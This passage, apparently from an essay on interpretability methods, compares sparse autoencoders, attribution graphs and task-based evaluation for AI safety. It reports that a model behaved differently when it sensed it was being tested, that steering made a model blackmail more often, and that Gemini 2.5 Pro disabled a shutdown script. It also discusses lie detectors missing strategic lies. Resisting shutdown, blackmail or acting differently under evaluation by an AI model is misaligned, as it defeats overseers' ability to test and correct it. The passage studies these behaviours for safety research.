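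Suppose two models refuse every test request for help with poisoning someone. One refuses because it detects the danger, and the other because it detects the word "poison". Only the second is likely to help a user who asks for "something he won't taste in his tea". A developer who understands both mechanisms could predict this kind of failure without having thought of that request.

The prediction is only as good as the account of the mechanism. An account like Olah's memorising transcoder, which stopped being right when its input changed slightly, would not help predict behaviour in new situations.

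This argument is closest to the work of Anthropic's circuits researchers, including Ameisen and colleagues, who aim for mechanistic faithfulness as well as matching outputs. The most ambitious version, a plan Marks calls "enumerative safety", relies on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of the model's computation. It must be exhaustive because a correct description of one mechanism doesn't rule out another that becomes active only in new conditions.

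Current tools are far from meeting that standard. Marks, who also works at Anthropic, doubts that highly accurate interpretability is much more valuable than approximate interpretability. He reasons that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague version should be useful already. That is plausible for explaining common behaviour but less so for ruling out rare misbehaviour, because an account that explains 95% of a model's answers could still omit a mechanism that matters for safety.

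Researchers could test the argument by using attribution graphs to predict a model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt, and recording the predictions before running the model. The argument would be much stronger if these predictions were more accurate than those of people who had seen only the model's earlier answers, and if more faithful graphs gave better predictions. If several generations of more faithful transcoders did not improve the predictions, the argument's supporters would have good reason to abandon it.

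### Performance on tasks with a checkable answer

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers should judge even the most ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer a model by how well they perform on practical tasks, not by approximation error. The paper sets out the approach of DeepMind's interpretability team, which had deprioritised SAE research in 2025.

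The team bases this view partly on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and, in hindsight, thinks it made slow progress because it measured success by reconstruction and sparsity. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be, or what an SAE with a given error could do. The team learned more from tasks, including ones where its predictions failed.

They recommend choosing a "proxy task", which has a checkable result and tracks progress towards a goal that researchers can't yet test directly. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task could be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. They also want evidence that doesn't depend on interpretability concepts. In their view, showing that a steering vector makes a model blackmail someone more often is better evidence than showing that a latent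 is "causally meaningful" and seems to represent awareness of tests.

Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The best method for suppressing the model's awareness that it was being tested used a direction from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and SAE latents did not work better. The researchers only partly understood the model, but the intervention still revealed a problem with the safety tests.

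DeepMind's researchers investigated another example without needing access to the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the maths problems, it always complied.

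The main weakness of this approach is that a tool can do well on the task for the wrong reason. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get an excellent benchmark score and still miss every strategic lie. Task-based evaluation is therefore also subject to the errors that make a bad measurement look predictive, and researchers need to keep changing the test conditions.

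Tasks can also be a poor guide during research. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet 4.5 work, finds them useful mainly as a final check. In that work, many steering directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. If the researchers had searched for the direction that caused the most misbehaviour, the misbehaviour rate they found would have been a poor measure of the model's hidden tendencies.

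The DeepMind team should change their minds if a complex method clearly outperformed prompting, probes and simple steering on an important task, and they say they would welcome such a method. The case for relying on tasks would be weaker if the tools that did best on them repeatedly failed on later models or on misbehaviour that nobody had planted.

### Discovery and decisions

How much validation an SAE needs also depends on its use. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. In their account, the main negative results come from tasks where researchers specify a concept in advance and try to detect it, steer with it or remove it. The positive results come from tasks where researchers are looking for the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

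In the headline study, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of text and chose latents that predicted how much attention a headline received. They then turned the labels of those latents into hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model for ideas, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful.

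A much worse measurement can still be useful for discovery. Suppose a latent for political protests is inactive on 60% of headlines about protests. Once it has suggested that protests might affect clicks, a researcher can read 1,000 headlines, mark the ones about protests and compare how many clicks they received. The latent's mistakes don't affect that comparison. But a website that used the latent to find every headline about protests would miss 60% of them. Peng and colleagues similarly say that unreliability directly harms detection and steering.

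An unreliable latent may also cause a researcher to miss a discovery. If a concept has a true correlation of 0.3 with clicks and the latent's reliability is 0.25, the observed correlation is only 0.15, and the researcher may never choose that latent. A dictionary may also have no latent for the concept. Checking the ideas an SAE suggests doesn't reveal the ones it missed.

The distinction between discovering unknown concepts and working with known ones explains many of the results, but not all. In AuditBench, the agent had to discover a hidden behaviour, and SAEs gave it little help. Marks also notes that searching the training data by meaning did well in his team's auditing game, so an SAE can make a real discovery that a simpler tool would also have made. Peng and colleagues cite newer work with encouraging results on known concepts, and they don't claim that SAEs can never be useful there.

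DeepMind's researchers largely agree that SAEs are good at discovery. The remaining disagreement is partly about how much discovery matters. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to known problems for which researchers lack suitable data. Peng and colleagues accept that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts may see little reason to invest more in SAEs.

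An experiment could test Peng and colleagues' case for using SAEs for discovery by randomly giving auditors either SAEs or an equally well-developed alternative. If the auditors with SAEs found more hidden problems, particularly ones nobody had described in the training data, that would strongly support the case. Repeated failures with capable auditors and better SAE tools would count against it.

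An SAE used for discovery sometimes still needs validation. If a developer uses an SAE to search a model for problems and finds a suspicious latent, further tests can show whether the suspicion is correct. If the search finds nothing and the developer releases the model for that reason, the developer needs to know how often the same search misses a problem in models known to have one.
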